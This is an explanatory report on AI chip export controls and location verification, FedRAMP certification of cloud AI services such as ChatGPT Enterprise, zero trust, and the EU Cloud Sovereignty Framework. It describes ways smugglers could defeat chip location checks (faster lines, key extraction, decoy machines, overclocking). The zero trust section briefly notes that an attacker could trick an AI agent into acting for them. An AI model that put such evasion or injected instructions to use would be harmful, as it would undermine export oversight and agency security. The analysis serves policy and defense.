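Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips* reports that the main worry in Washington is that Gulf states could give China a back door to American technology. Chavez argues that without effective oversight and continuing US leverage, the Gulf projects could end up American in name only. When he wrote, Stargate UAE had no formal oversight mechanism like the one in the Microsoft agreement, and the US and UAE governments were still negotiating the security conditions.

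G42 responds that its controls and planned tracking will make the use of the chips transparent. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told reporters that the tracking could be "unprecedented" and give American policymakers confidence that restricted users cannot get access, according to Circuit. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) notes that BIS justifies the UAE's special status by the country's military partnership with the US and its commitment to preventing diversion.

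The military partnership is a reason to expect cooperation from the UAE government, but it is weak evidence that G42 knows who is behind each customer account. Helberg's argument is more relevant, but it depends on a system that G42 had only announced.

Washington's strongest safeguard may be G42's need for more chips, since BIS can let the approval lapse in April 2027. The threat of a lapse is less credible if carrying it out would also hurt the US. EnterpriseAM points out that the UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion of investment in the US and is a big investor in American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. BIS would therefore have to weigh any breach it found at G42 against interests unrelated to chip security.

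## Checking where an AI chip is

G42 has promised location checks for its US chips, and Congress is close to requiring that all advanced AI chips sold abroad have some safeguard against smuggling. One technique is *delay-based location verification*, in which a server measures how long a chip takes to respond to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick response shows that the chip is near the server. A regulator could check thousands of chips a day this way without sending anyone to a data center.

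### From a delay to a distance

Each advanced AI chip contains a unique secret key that it can use to sign messages. The verifier also needs *landmark servers*, which are trusted computers at known locations. A check then has five steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
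4. The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other servers repeat the process, and the verifier works out where their limits overlap.

The number has to be new and unpredictable each time. Otherwise someone could record the chip's answers, move the chip, and play the answers back from a computer at the old address.

Light travels through optical fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond. The message has to reach the chip and return, so the server halves the time:

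*greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed*

This gives about 100 km for each millisecond.

Suppose an exporter has a license to send chips to Kuala Lumpur, and a regulator suspects that one of them is in Shenzhen. Servers in Singapore, Bangkok and Jakarta measure round-trip times to the chip of 6, 18 and 13 milliseconds. The chip must therefore be within 600 km of Singapore, 1,800 km of Bangkok and 1,300 km of Jakarta. The table compares these limits with the approximate distances from each server to six cities.

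| Possible location | From Singapore (limit 600 km) | From Bangkok (limit 1,800 km) | From Jakarta (limit 1,300 km) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia (declared) | 310 km | 1,190 km | 1,190 km | Possible |
| Singapore | 0 km | 1,430 km | 910 km | Possible |
| Pekanbaru, Indonesia | 280 km | 1,480 km | 960 km | Possible |
| Ipoh, Malaysia | 470 km | 1,020 km | 1,360 km | Ruled out |
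| Palembang, Indonesia | 490 km | 1,920 km | 430 km | Ruled out |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 1,730 km | 3,290 km | Ruled out |

Shenzhen is more than four times as far from Singapore as the Singapore measurement allows, although the Bangkok measurement alone would not have ruled it out. The overlap of the three circles includes parts of Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. The regulator now knows that the chip is not in China, but not which country it is in.

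Real networks make the circles larger. Cables take detours, network equipment holds messages briefly, and the chip needs time to sign. If the answer to the Singapore server took 30 milliseconds, the chip could be in Shenzhen, or it could be next door on a slow connection. Because a long delay doesn't prove that a chip is far away, a useful rule would have to require each chip to show that it is close to its declared site. If a chip answered too slowly or not at all, the regulator would have to find out whether someone had moved it or just unplugged it.

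According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for adding security features to AI chips, delay measurements are typically very imprecise but can be very precise if a server is close by. The proposal also describes a version that protects the owner's privacy, in which the chip would measure the delays itself and report only that it was in an allowed area.

### Ways to cheat

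A smuggler who moves a chip to Shenzhen has to make it seem closer to Singapore than it is. Avellar and Grunewald warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) that smugglers could shorten the delay with private high-speed lines, or take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

A faster line helps most if the verifier converts time into distance by assuming ordinary, indirect internet routes. Assuming the speed of light in fiber protects the verifier against a more direct cable, but not against radio signals, which travel through air about 50% faster than light through glass. The strictest limit is therefore 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, which would make the radius of every circle 50% larger than the fiber limit does.

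Someone who extracts a chip's secret key can also load it onto a decoy computer at the declared site, which then answers in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. Such an attacker might be able to read the key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope.

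### Identifying a chip without its key

Tee and Happel propose to identify chips by small manufacturing differences. Their program runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, and makes its many processors race to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the processors take their turns differs between GPUs of the same model, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Changing the program's starting number, called a seed, alters the race and produces a different fingerprint.

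Before selling a GPU, the manufacturer would record its fingerprints for a large set of seeds. Later, a server would send the GPU one of those seeds and check both the fingerprint and the response time. Using each seed only once would prevent a decoy from replaying an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran it 10 times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the manufacturer's records and tried to match the other two to the right GPU. A single run matched correctly 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from two runs, accuracy rose to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

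The researchers tested only whether they could identify the GPUs, and did not try to locate them. They have not yet shown that a fingerprint survives shipping, restarts and changes in temperature, or that an attacker can't simulate it. With many thousands of GPUs, close matches would be more common, so the manufacturer would probably have to record more fingerprints for each GPU. Someone would also have to take the first fingerprints of GPUs already in use, and make sure they were the right GPUs.

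Timing may be the hardest problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and the server has to subtract this from the response time to find the travel time. If a smuggler made the program run 1% faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed, it would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. To keep the error below 100 km, the server would need to know the running time to within 1 millisecond, or about 0.03%. A secret signing key is easier to steal, but signing needs much less computation.

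### Tests of claimed locations

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of delay-based verification has worked on Nvidia's H100, but give no figures for its accuracy. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives more detailed results for a method meant to help customers check what a cloud provider has rented them. Customers can use it without the provider's cooperation or a key from Nvidia.

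A *topology certificate* is a small file of measurements that a third party can check without a GPU. It is meant to show that a provider's GPU is the same one as before, is the advertised model, and is roughly where the provider claims.

To check the GPU's model, the customer measures how long each of its processors takes to read different parts of the memory. Nvidia's B200 consists of two joined pieces of silicon, so its processors fell into two groups of 74. Each processor took about 30 clock cycles longer to read memory on the other piece than on its own. The older V100 showed no such split, so a provider could not easily pass it off as a B200.

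Alpay and Alpay checked location by measuring round-trip times between rented machines and public network landmarks. They used the speed limit for signals in fiber to test the claimed site and a list of false ones.

| Machine | Landmarks that gave a measurement | Tightest distance limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine said to be in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out nine false sites but not Reykjavik |
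| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 false sites |
| B200 | 169, one of them discarded | 79 km | Within 44 km of the claimed site; ruled out all 11 false sites |

(For Sofia, the paper's text counts 11 false sites, but its table of results lists only ten.)

The discarded landmark had reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was impossible from its registered position. The error was easy to spot because the other 168 landmarks gave consistent results. It would be harder to spot if an attacker controlled many of the landmarks.

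Ruling out Sydney for a machine in Sofia is also easy. Export officials would more often need to distinguish neighboring countries, and only the B200 result comes close to being precise enough for that. The providers also had no reason to cheat. Alpay and Alpay argue that a fingerprint of the GPU would defeat a provider that forwarded messages to a GPU elsewhere. But for the B200, the landmarks timed replies from a network port on the host machine, and the fingerprint was measured separately. A provider could apparently keep a machine at the claimed site to answer the landmarks and send the customer's work to a GPU in another country.

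The tests show that approximate location checks work when the owner is honest and landmarks are close, but not how well the checks would work against a smuggler.

### Compared with visits and paperwork

Avellar and Grunewald compare several ways for BIS, exporters or outside auditors to check where chips are. They chose methods that could be in use within about a year. The table gives their rating of each method and its main weakness.

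| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusion and cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive; costly and labor-intensive | Staged equipment |
| Live video from fixed cameras or a guided walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive; cheaper than a visit | Faked video |
| Random requests to send in a chip | High | Relatively invasive; needs trained staff and secure storage | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
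| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive; under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmark servers | Manipulated delays; no view of chips in transit |

Only the delay-based method has a cost estimate, which comes from a 2024 report by the think tank where Grunewald works. Even if the servers monitored only 100,000 chips, they would cost $25–125 per chip per year, which is small compared with a chip's price of around $30,000. But the "high" rating seems generous, because nobody appears to have tested the method against smugglers in the field.

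Inspections have a better record, though smugglers can also fool inspectors. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers were set out in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted serial numbers would have found nothing missing. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest checking that equipment works and, for stronger proof, having a powered-on chip sign a message.

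Requesting randomly chosen chips is a cheaper way to examine real hardware. BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office. This would probably cause little disruption, since operators of one group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. But the deadline looks too generous. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so smugglers could bring back a few chips in time, though they would struggle to return hundreds.

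Tracing export documents is the method closest to a company stating where its own chips are, because the exporter's own staff could do it. It might catch a careless seller, but Avellar and Grunewald consider it meaningful only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

They recommend combining methods. Delay-based checks could run continuously, and an odd result would trigger a video check or a visit. The checks don't work until the owner has installed and connected the chips, so a shipment could still disappear on the way. A registry would help, because officials can't notice that a chip has failed to report unless they know it exists.

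In this plan, chipmakers such as Nvidia would write the firmware and set up the landmark servers. They know the hardware best, but they also profit from selling to the customers they would be checking, so an outside auditor would need access to the raw measurements.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia has moved closer to such a system. In August 2025, it argued that its chips should not contain kill switches or back doors because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). That December, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software for data centers and said its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology. The software, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026.

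On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI computing power. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as one of the largest training runs uses. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are still there.

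The customer installs a program on its servers that sends data about the GPUs to a cloud service run by Nvidia. Nvidia says in its technical description that the program can read data but cannot change the server's settings. On the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the GPU also signs a statement about its identity and configuration. The older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, can use the software but not this feature.

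Nvidia says its software groups GPUs by the location the customer gave when enrolling them, but does not mention a check based on communication delays. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software does use such delays to assess location. This matters because a location supplied by the customer is only a claim, even if the GPU's identity is certain. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits or when the requirement will start.

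Nvidia has also not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize neoclouds that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. It can't use the software to disable a smuggled GPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A smuggler would not install the program. Nvidia could still notice that GPUs it had sold to a neocloud were not reporting, but a front company that never called itself a neocloud might escape the requirement.

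### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require such checks. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Pressure for stricter export controls grew in November amid scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed had helped supply restricted chips to China.

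By December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act had cleared the last approval it needed for inclusion in the annual defense bill, according to the reporter Eastland, who cited people familiar with the negotiations. Congress had not yet released the defense bill's final text or passed it. The defense bill has passed every year for half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law.

Eastland reports that the negotiators made few changes to the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House committee approved. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a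 country of concern. Commerce could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including on-site audits, signed statements by companies and delay-based checks.

If Commerce accepted company statements, the law would add little to the evidence exporters already collect. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" audits, which would let smugglers prepare for a scheduled visit. The Super Micro case supports her objection. Commerce could address it by requiring unannounced inspections, even if Congress doesn't change the wording.

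The bill's sponsors said in 2025 that the necessary technology already existed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, replied in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could track its chips (interview summarized in Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster acknowledged that Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to the magazine's questions.

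Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require its own location software, which makes the industry association's claim of "infeasible" hard to defend. The bill also requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so Commerce could use inspections instead if delay-based checks proved unreliable. The association's claim of "untested" is easier to defend, because the published experiments used a few rented machines and nobody tried to defeat the checks.

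Chipmakers could also benefit from reliable checks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that such checks would give governments less reason to extend export controls to countries through which smugglers might send chips. BIS now requires licenses for Malaysia and four other countries because of this smuggling risk. An executive at International Computer Concepts, a US company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly adopt Nvidia's software if it helped customers get approval.

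Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a license to operate advanced GPUs. Someone would have to verify the license before a GPU could connect. O'Gara and colleagues describe a version in which the chip itself would not work without a valid license. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply much more directly to this design than to a location check, because an attacker who could interfere with the licenses might be able to shut down a data center.

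### A chip in the right place

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who uses a chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Kuala Lumpur, and landmark servers will correctly locate them there. The US rule on remote customers exists for this reason, and the AI Overwatch Act, also due to be part of the defense bill, now has provisions on remote access too. Avellar and Grunewald treat this as a separate problem and suggest auditing how much computing power cloud providers supply to each customer.

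The signal delay that can reveal a smuggled chip barely affects someone using a chip remotely. A message takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back through fiber, and about 17 even by radio, so a chip in Shenzhen could not reply to the Singapore server as quickly as a nearby chip would. A customer in Shenzhen who sends a training job to Kuala Lumpur faces a similar delay, but would hardly notice it in a job that runs for weeks.

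## Government approval of cloud AI services

A government office that uses an AI chatbot rarely runs any of the machines behind it. The company that sells the chatbot may rent servers from a large cloud provider, use a second firm's software to log people in, and send crash reports to a third. Before officials enter confidential material, someone has to decide which of these parts an auditor will examine. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA) runs the program that sets the rules for this, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). FedRAMP certifies a cloud service once, and each agency can reuse the evidence when it decides whether to use the service.

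Export controls restrict who gets computing power, whereas FedRAMP protects the data that agencies put into a cloud service. A part of the service therefore matters for FedRAMP only if it could expose or alter that data, or block access to it.

### The authorization boundary

Under FedRAMP's older method, each provider drew an *authorization boundary*, a line on a diagram around everything an assessor would examine. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2025) traces the term to a White House circular on information systems. Under that circular, the boundary includes every component that an official authorizes to operate and excludes connected systems with their own authorization.

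Deciding what to include in an assessment is simple for a server room with one cable leading out, but it was harder for cloud services. If a single login system served both commercial and government customers, including it could bring much of the commercial business into the assessment, while excluding it left a route to federal data unexamined. A provider might also depend on an outside email or error-tracking company that had no federal authorization.

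The third problem was metadata, such as a record that a Justice Department lawyer opened a certain file at 11 p.m., which could help a spy even without the file itself. Schellman, a firm that assesses cloud providers, reports that FedRAMP never finalized its draft boundary guidance because the parties couldn't agree on how much protection different types of data needed.

FedRAMP made another attempt at a boundary policy with a draft in January 2025. Later that year, it replaced the draft with a proposal that left most metadata out of the assessment. Mondaq's *FedRAMP 20x Update on Significant Change Process and Assessment Scope Standards* quotes the aim as "a simple and reasonable test" for what to include.

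### The Minimum Assessment Scope

The current test is part of the Consolidated Rules that FedRAMP finalized in June 2026. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires a provider to list "all information resources that are likely to handle federal customer data", as well as any that are "likely to impact the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of that data. These resources make up the service that FedRAMP certifies.

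Much depends on the terms, which FedRAMP (2026) defines separately.

| Term | FedRAMP's definition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Federal customer data | Material that agencies or their users "upload, store, or otherwise supply to a cloud service" | Leaves out account information, telemetry and other metadata that the provider generates |
| Handle | "any possible action taken with information" | Covers a system that only passes data along |
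| Information resource | "information and related resources, such as personnel, equipment, funds, and information technology" | Covers staff and procedures as well as machines |
| Likely | "A reasonable degree of probability based on context" | Leaves borderline cases to judgment |

Suppose a company offers agencies a service that transcribes recorded meetings. The test would sort its parts roughly as follows.

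| Part | In scope? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that process the recordings | Yes | They handle federal customer data |
| Tool that installs new code on those servers | Yes | It never sees a recording, but a bad update could leak them all |
| Outside error-tracking service | Depends | A bare crash report is metadata; one that includes a piece of transcript is not |
| Public marketing website, on separate machines | No | It neither handles the data nor affects its security |
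| App that an agency installs on its own phones | Usually no | FedRAMP excludes separately delivered software that the provider doesn't fully manage |

Under the test, metadata isn't federal customer data, but the provider must include it if it could affect that data's security, as a log containing passwords would. For an outside service that meets the test, the provider documents how it uses the service, why it needs it, and what it does to limit the damage if the service fails or leaks data. The outside company doesn't necessarily need its own certification.

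The hardest part is predicting which systems could affect the data. In 2023, hackers linked to China forged login tokens with a stolen signing key from Microsoft's consumer login system. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later described how a flaw in Microsoft's software let the tokens also open mailboxes at the State and Commerce departments. The consumer system stored no government email, so a test that covered only systems handling government data would have excluded it. FedRAMP's current wording could include such a system, but only if the provider recognizes the connection beforehand.

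The rule has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026. Already certified services must follow it from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until the first independent assessment they start after that date.

### Key security indicators

FedRAMP now offers two types of certification. Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans and is named after the fifth revision of NIST SP 800-53, the catalog of controls that G42 also cites. The newer type, 20x, relies mainly on measured outcomes. Either type can be Class A, B, C or D. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), Class A is a new transitional class, while B, C and D correspond to the old Low, Moderate and High levels.

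Under 20x, a provider has to demonstrate *key security indicators*, which are short statements of conditions that should hold. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires, for example, that the provider regularly review whether its machines limit inbound and outbound traffic, and whether each user or device can reach only what it needs. The provider must also be able to generate a real-time inventory, and check its settings for "drift", meaning changes that move a system away from its assessed state.

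A provider could meet the traffic indicator with a program that checks the firewall's settings against an approved version every hour. If an engineer opens a forbidden connection, the program raises an alert at the next check. FedRAMP argues that waiting for a later audit to review engineering changes takes too long and costs too much.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* guidance calls this approach a "continuous validation model", but the rules and indicators use "persistently", which allows gaps between checks as long as the provider plans and documents them. FedRAMP acknowledges in a note to the definitions that federal security policies have historically misused "continuous". In the pilot phase, FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* set a three-month interval for things that don't run on computers, such as staff procedures, but the current definition of "persistently" has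 no fixed interval.

FedRAMP also limits how providers can use AI to produce evidence. A generative model's output can't count as "deterministic telemetry", FedRAMP's term for verifiable readings taken directly from a system. A provider could use a chatbot to summarize its firewall logs, but couldn't present the summary as a factual record of what the firewall did.

An independent assessor examines Class B to D services at least once a year. Under 20x, the assessor covers every indicator each year, while under Rev5 some controls can go up to three years between assessments. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) separates evidence that a measure exists from evidence that it works. For a firewall, the provider first shows that the blocking rules are in place, and then that the firewall is blocking traffic. Assessors must review the measures themselves, including the code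 where appropriate, and can't rely only on documents or screenshots.

The results go into a Security Decision Record, which replaces the System Security Plan. FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) includes both the assessor's findings and the provider's responses, so an agency can see where they disagree.

### OpenAI's government service

In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for federal workers. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list. The FedRAMP marketplace lists the service as certified at Class C under the 20x pilot, with a status date of January 9, 2026, and one agency authorization. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the FedRAMP Moderate authorization for both ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, which lets other software use its models.

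The document that defines the exact scope is in an OpenAI portal for agencies. The features that the government version supports are public and give a rough guide to the scope. The table follows OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* as it stood in late November 2026.

| Part of the service | In the government version | Not in the government version |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the API | Flagship GPT models and models from Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program | Life science, image, speech, transcription and real-time models |
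| Web search in ChatGPT | Search of pages that OpenAI has already stored | Live search |
| API requests | Requests sent to a separate government address | Requests sent to the commercial address |
| ChatGPT on the web | Chat mode | Other modes |
| Desktop app | Chat, Work and Codex modes in a special configuration | The standard configuration |

The search restriction limits the data that leaves the system. In a live search, an official's query might reach outside websites and reveal what the agency is investigating. A search of stored pages can stay within OpenAI's systems, though the results may be out of date.

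It is less clear whether FedRAMP covers the desktop app. OpenAI supplies a government configuration for it, but FedRAMP generally excludes software that agencies install on their own machines. If that exclusion applies, OpenAI's servers would be in scope, but the agency would have to secure the app. ChatGPT Gov, a separate product, leaves even more of the work to the customer. OpenAI describes it as a front end that agencies install and manage in their own Microsoft cloud environment.

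The service also changes quickly. In mid-October, OpenAI's general desktop support for government customers covered only a command-line tool, which they had to run in one exact version with an unmodified settings file. The desktop app was in limited rollout. By late November, OpenAI listed the app as available, with features including automations and plug-ins. OpenAI says it adds features through FedRAMP's process for reporting significant changes, which requires an in-depth assessment of changes that bring substantial new risks and lets others go ahead with less review.

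FedRAMP certification provides much less assurance about the security of OpenAI's model weights. Someone who altered the weights could corrupt the answers agencies receive, so the systems that protect the weights from tampering should be in scope. But a thief who only copied the weights would not necessarily expose any federal customer data, since OpenAI says it doesn't train on customers' data. The theft might not be a reportable incident, because FedRAMP's definition covers only incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data.

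### Cost, self-reporting and inherited risk

FedRAMP has long had a reputation for being expensive. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2024 that cost estimates from agencies and providers ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions. FedRAMP is addressing this with automation, but it originally claimed only that it could automate most of the assessment for "simple cloud-native services". A service with its own AI models, desktop app and plug-ins does not clearly fit that description. Providers also need engineers to build the checks, and FedRAMP's guidance on what the checks should involve is "intentionally vague" because, it says, services differ so much.

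A more serious concern is that the provider determines the scope, designs the checks and usually hires the assessor. The assessor is even allowed to advise the provider on improving its security, unless that is likely to compromise the assessment. However, assessors need FedRAMP's recognition and must examine technical evidence, and FedRAMP makes the final decision. It can also assess a service directly, but describes this as "extremely rare".

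These safeguards are better at catching failures within the scope than errors in how the scope was defined. If a provider leaves a server off its list, the automated checks will not report problems on that server, however often they run. An assessor would have to look for the omission by tracing data flows or comparing the list with network records and bills.

Agencies also inherit risk from a cloud provider's suppliers. A well-run service can still depend on a weak supplier, and the agency may get only the provider's description of that supplier. FedRAMP (2026) lets providers support a certification at Class A, the lowest class, with a SOC 2 Type II report, which can leave out subcontractors. FedRAMP describes Class A as offering only minimal assurance, so the problem is mainly that a hurried buyer may see "FedRAMP Certified" and not check the class.

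Agencies remain responsible for their own decisions. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of the rules, keeps the older concept of a boundary for the agency's own information system and includes the cloud service within it. However, Davis Wright Tremaine notes that providers no longer have to report incidents that involve only a "potential" loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. This should reduce false alarms, but an agency may learn about a real problem later.

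### Zero trust

FedRAMP's scope determines what an assessor examines, not which machines should trust each other. Treating everything inside a boundary as trustworthy is dangerous. If every server on an internal network accepts requests from every other machine, an intruder who gets in with one employee's stolen password can move from the email system to the payroll records and then to the customer database.

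*Zero Trust Architecture*, or SP 800-207, which NIST published in 2020, starts from the assumption that an attacker may already be inside. Being on the internal network is therefore not by itself a reason for trust, and neither is using a computer that the organization owns. In NIST's design, each request for access goes through three components:

1. A *policy enforcement point* stands between the user and the resource and holds the request.
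2. A *policy engine* decides whether to allow it, based on who the user is, the condition of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and any signs of an attack.
3. A *policy administrator* tells the enforcement point to open or close the connection.

Access lasts for one session and covers only what the user needs. An engineer allowed to restart a server at noon could be refused at midnight if their laptop has outdated software, even with the same password and network.

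A zero trust system still has boundaries. NIST calls the area behind an enforcement point an *implicit trust zone*, because everything in it relies on the check at the entrance. The aim is to make this zone as small as possible, perhaps a single database. An auditor then has many small boundaries to examine, but the system records each access decision.

The approach has limits, several of which NIST acknowledges. Someone who controls the policy engine can approve any request. A dishonest employee with legitimate access or an intruder with stolen credentials may look normal to the system, though either can reach less than on an open network. NIST also warned that an attacker might trick an AI agent into performing a task that the attacker isn't allowed to do. The agent's identity and access would be valid, but the instruction would come from the attacker.

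### The EU's Cloud Sovereignty Framework

European governments have an additional worry. Even if an American cloud service is secure against hackers, US authorities might be able to demand the data in it, or order the company to stop serving a customer. In October 2025, the European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for use in its own cloud purchases. It grades a provider on eight objectives, each with a weight in the overall score:

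| Objective | Weight | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Who owns and controls the provider? |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Which countries' laws can reach it? |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the data and the AI models that use it? |
| Operational | 15% | Could EU staff run the service without foreign help? |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where do the hardware and software come from? |
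| Technology | 15% | Can the customer inspect the technology or switch to another? |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Who runs the security operations, and under whose rules? |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | How dependent is the service on scarce energy and materials? |

The provider also gets one of five Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels (SEALs) for each objective. These measure European control, unlike the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues, which measure how sure an auditor can be.

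| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No sovereignty | Non-EU parties have exclusive control, entirely under non-EU law |
| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce; non-EU parties still have exclusive control |
| SEAL-2 | Data sovereignty | EU law is enforceable, but important non-EU dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Digital resilience | EU parties have meaningful but not full influence; non-EU control is marginal |
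| SEAL-4 | Full digital sovereignty | EU parties have complete control, only EU law applies, and there are no critical non-EU dependencies |

The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects bids that fall below it. The weighted score then helps rank the remaining bids.

### A server in Frankfurt and a warrant from Virginia

Suppose a German ministry stores its files in Frankfurt with a subsidiary of an American cloud company. The files would pass a test that checks only whether data is stored in the EU. But under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US provider that receives a valid order must hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is abroad. If the American parent can get the files from its subsidiary, a US court may be able to order it to hand them over.

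EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data in response to foreign court orders, so the company could face conflicting obligations. It could challenge the order, but the ministry would have to rely on the company to do so, and might not know the order existed. In June 2025, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry that he couldn't guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

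Customers can reduce the risk by encrypting their files and keeping the keys themselves, since the provider then has nothing readable to hand over. This works well for storage but less well for an AI service, because a model normally has to process a question as readable text, which the server's operator may also be able to read. Hardware that shields data during processing could help, but the customer has to trust its maker.

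Ownership is a better guide to foreign legal powers than location, but it isn't conclusive. US courts may also have jurisdiction over a European company with a large American business. European ownership doesn't make a service secure, and a small European provider could have weaker defenses than its American rivals.

### Objections to the framework and the coming EU law

The framework's weighted average can hide the weakness that matters most. A provider with no points for legal sovereignty could still score 90% if it had full marks elsewhere. Buyers can guard against this by setting minimum levels. A buyer that demands SEAL-3 for the legal objective would reject such a bid whatever its total score. The protection depends on how high each buyer sets the minimums.

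The top level may also be unrealistic for AI. Most large AI services run on chips designed in the United States and manufactured in Taiwan, so it is hard to claim that they have no critical non-EU dependencies. A buyer could accept a lower level for the supply chain and insist on a higher one for operations. This would be reasonable if the buyer mainly feared that foreign staff might read its data, but it would not help if the supply of chips stopped.

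The evidence has some of the same weaknesses as FedRAMP's. Bidders know their owners, suppliers and support contracts best, so the buyer relies largely on what they disclose. Ownership is easier to check than most security practices because company registers record it, but foreign influence can also come through a software license or a maintenance contract. A bidder's answers can become outdated if an American company buys it halfway through the contract.

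The framework is a purchasing tool and doesn't bind governments or companies across the EU. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act could go further. The Commission announced it in April 2025 with aims that included at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and developing a common policy on public purchases of cloud services. The Commission's work program scheduled the proposal for the first quarter of 2026.

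The European Parliament and the national governments have to agree on the act's text before it can become law. The EU's Data Act took almost two years from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, even a proposal made on schedule would not take effect until about the end of 2027.

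## Protecting model weights inside a data center

FedRAMP protects the data that agencies put into an AI service, but a thief could copy the model without touching that data. A developer that wants to keep its weights private therefore needs a separate zone for them inside the data center. If even one copy leaves the zone, the developer loses control of the weights because it can't recall the copy. US export law offers little help because BIS abolished its control on weights in November 2026.

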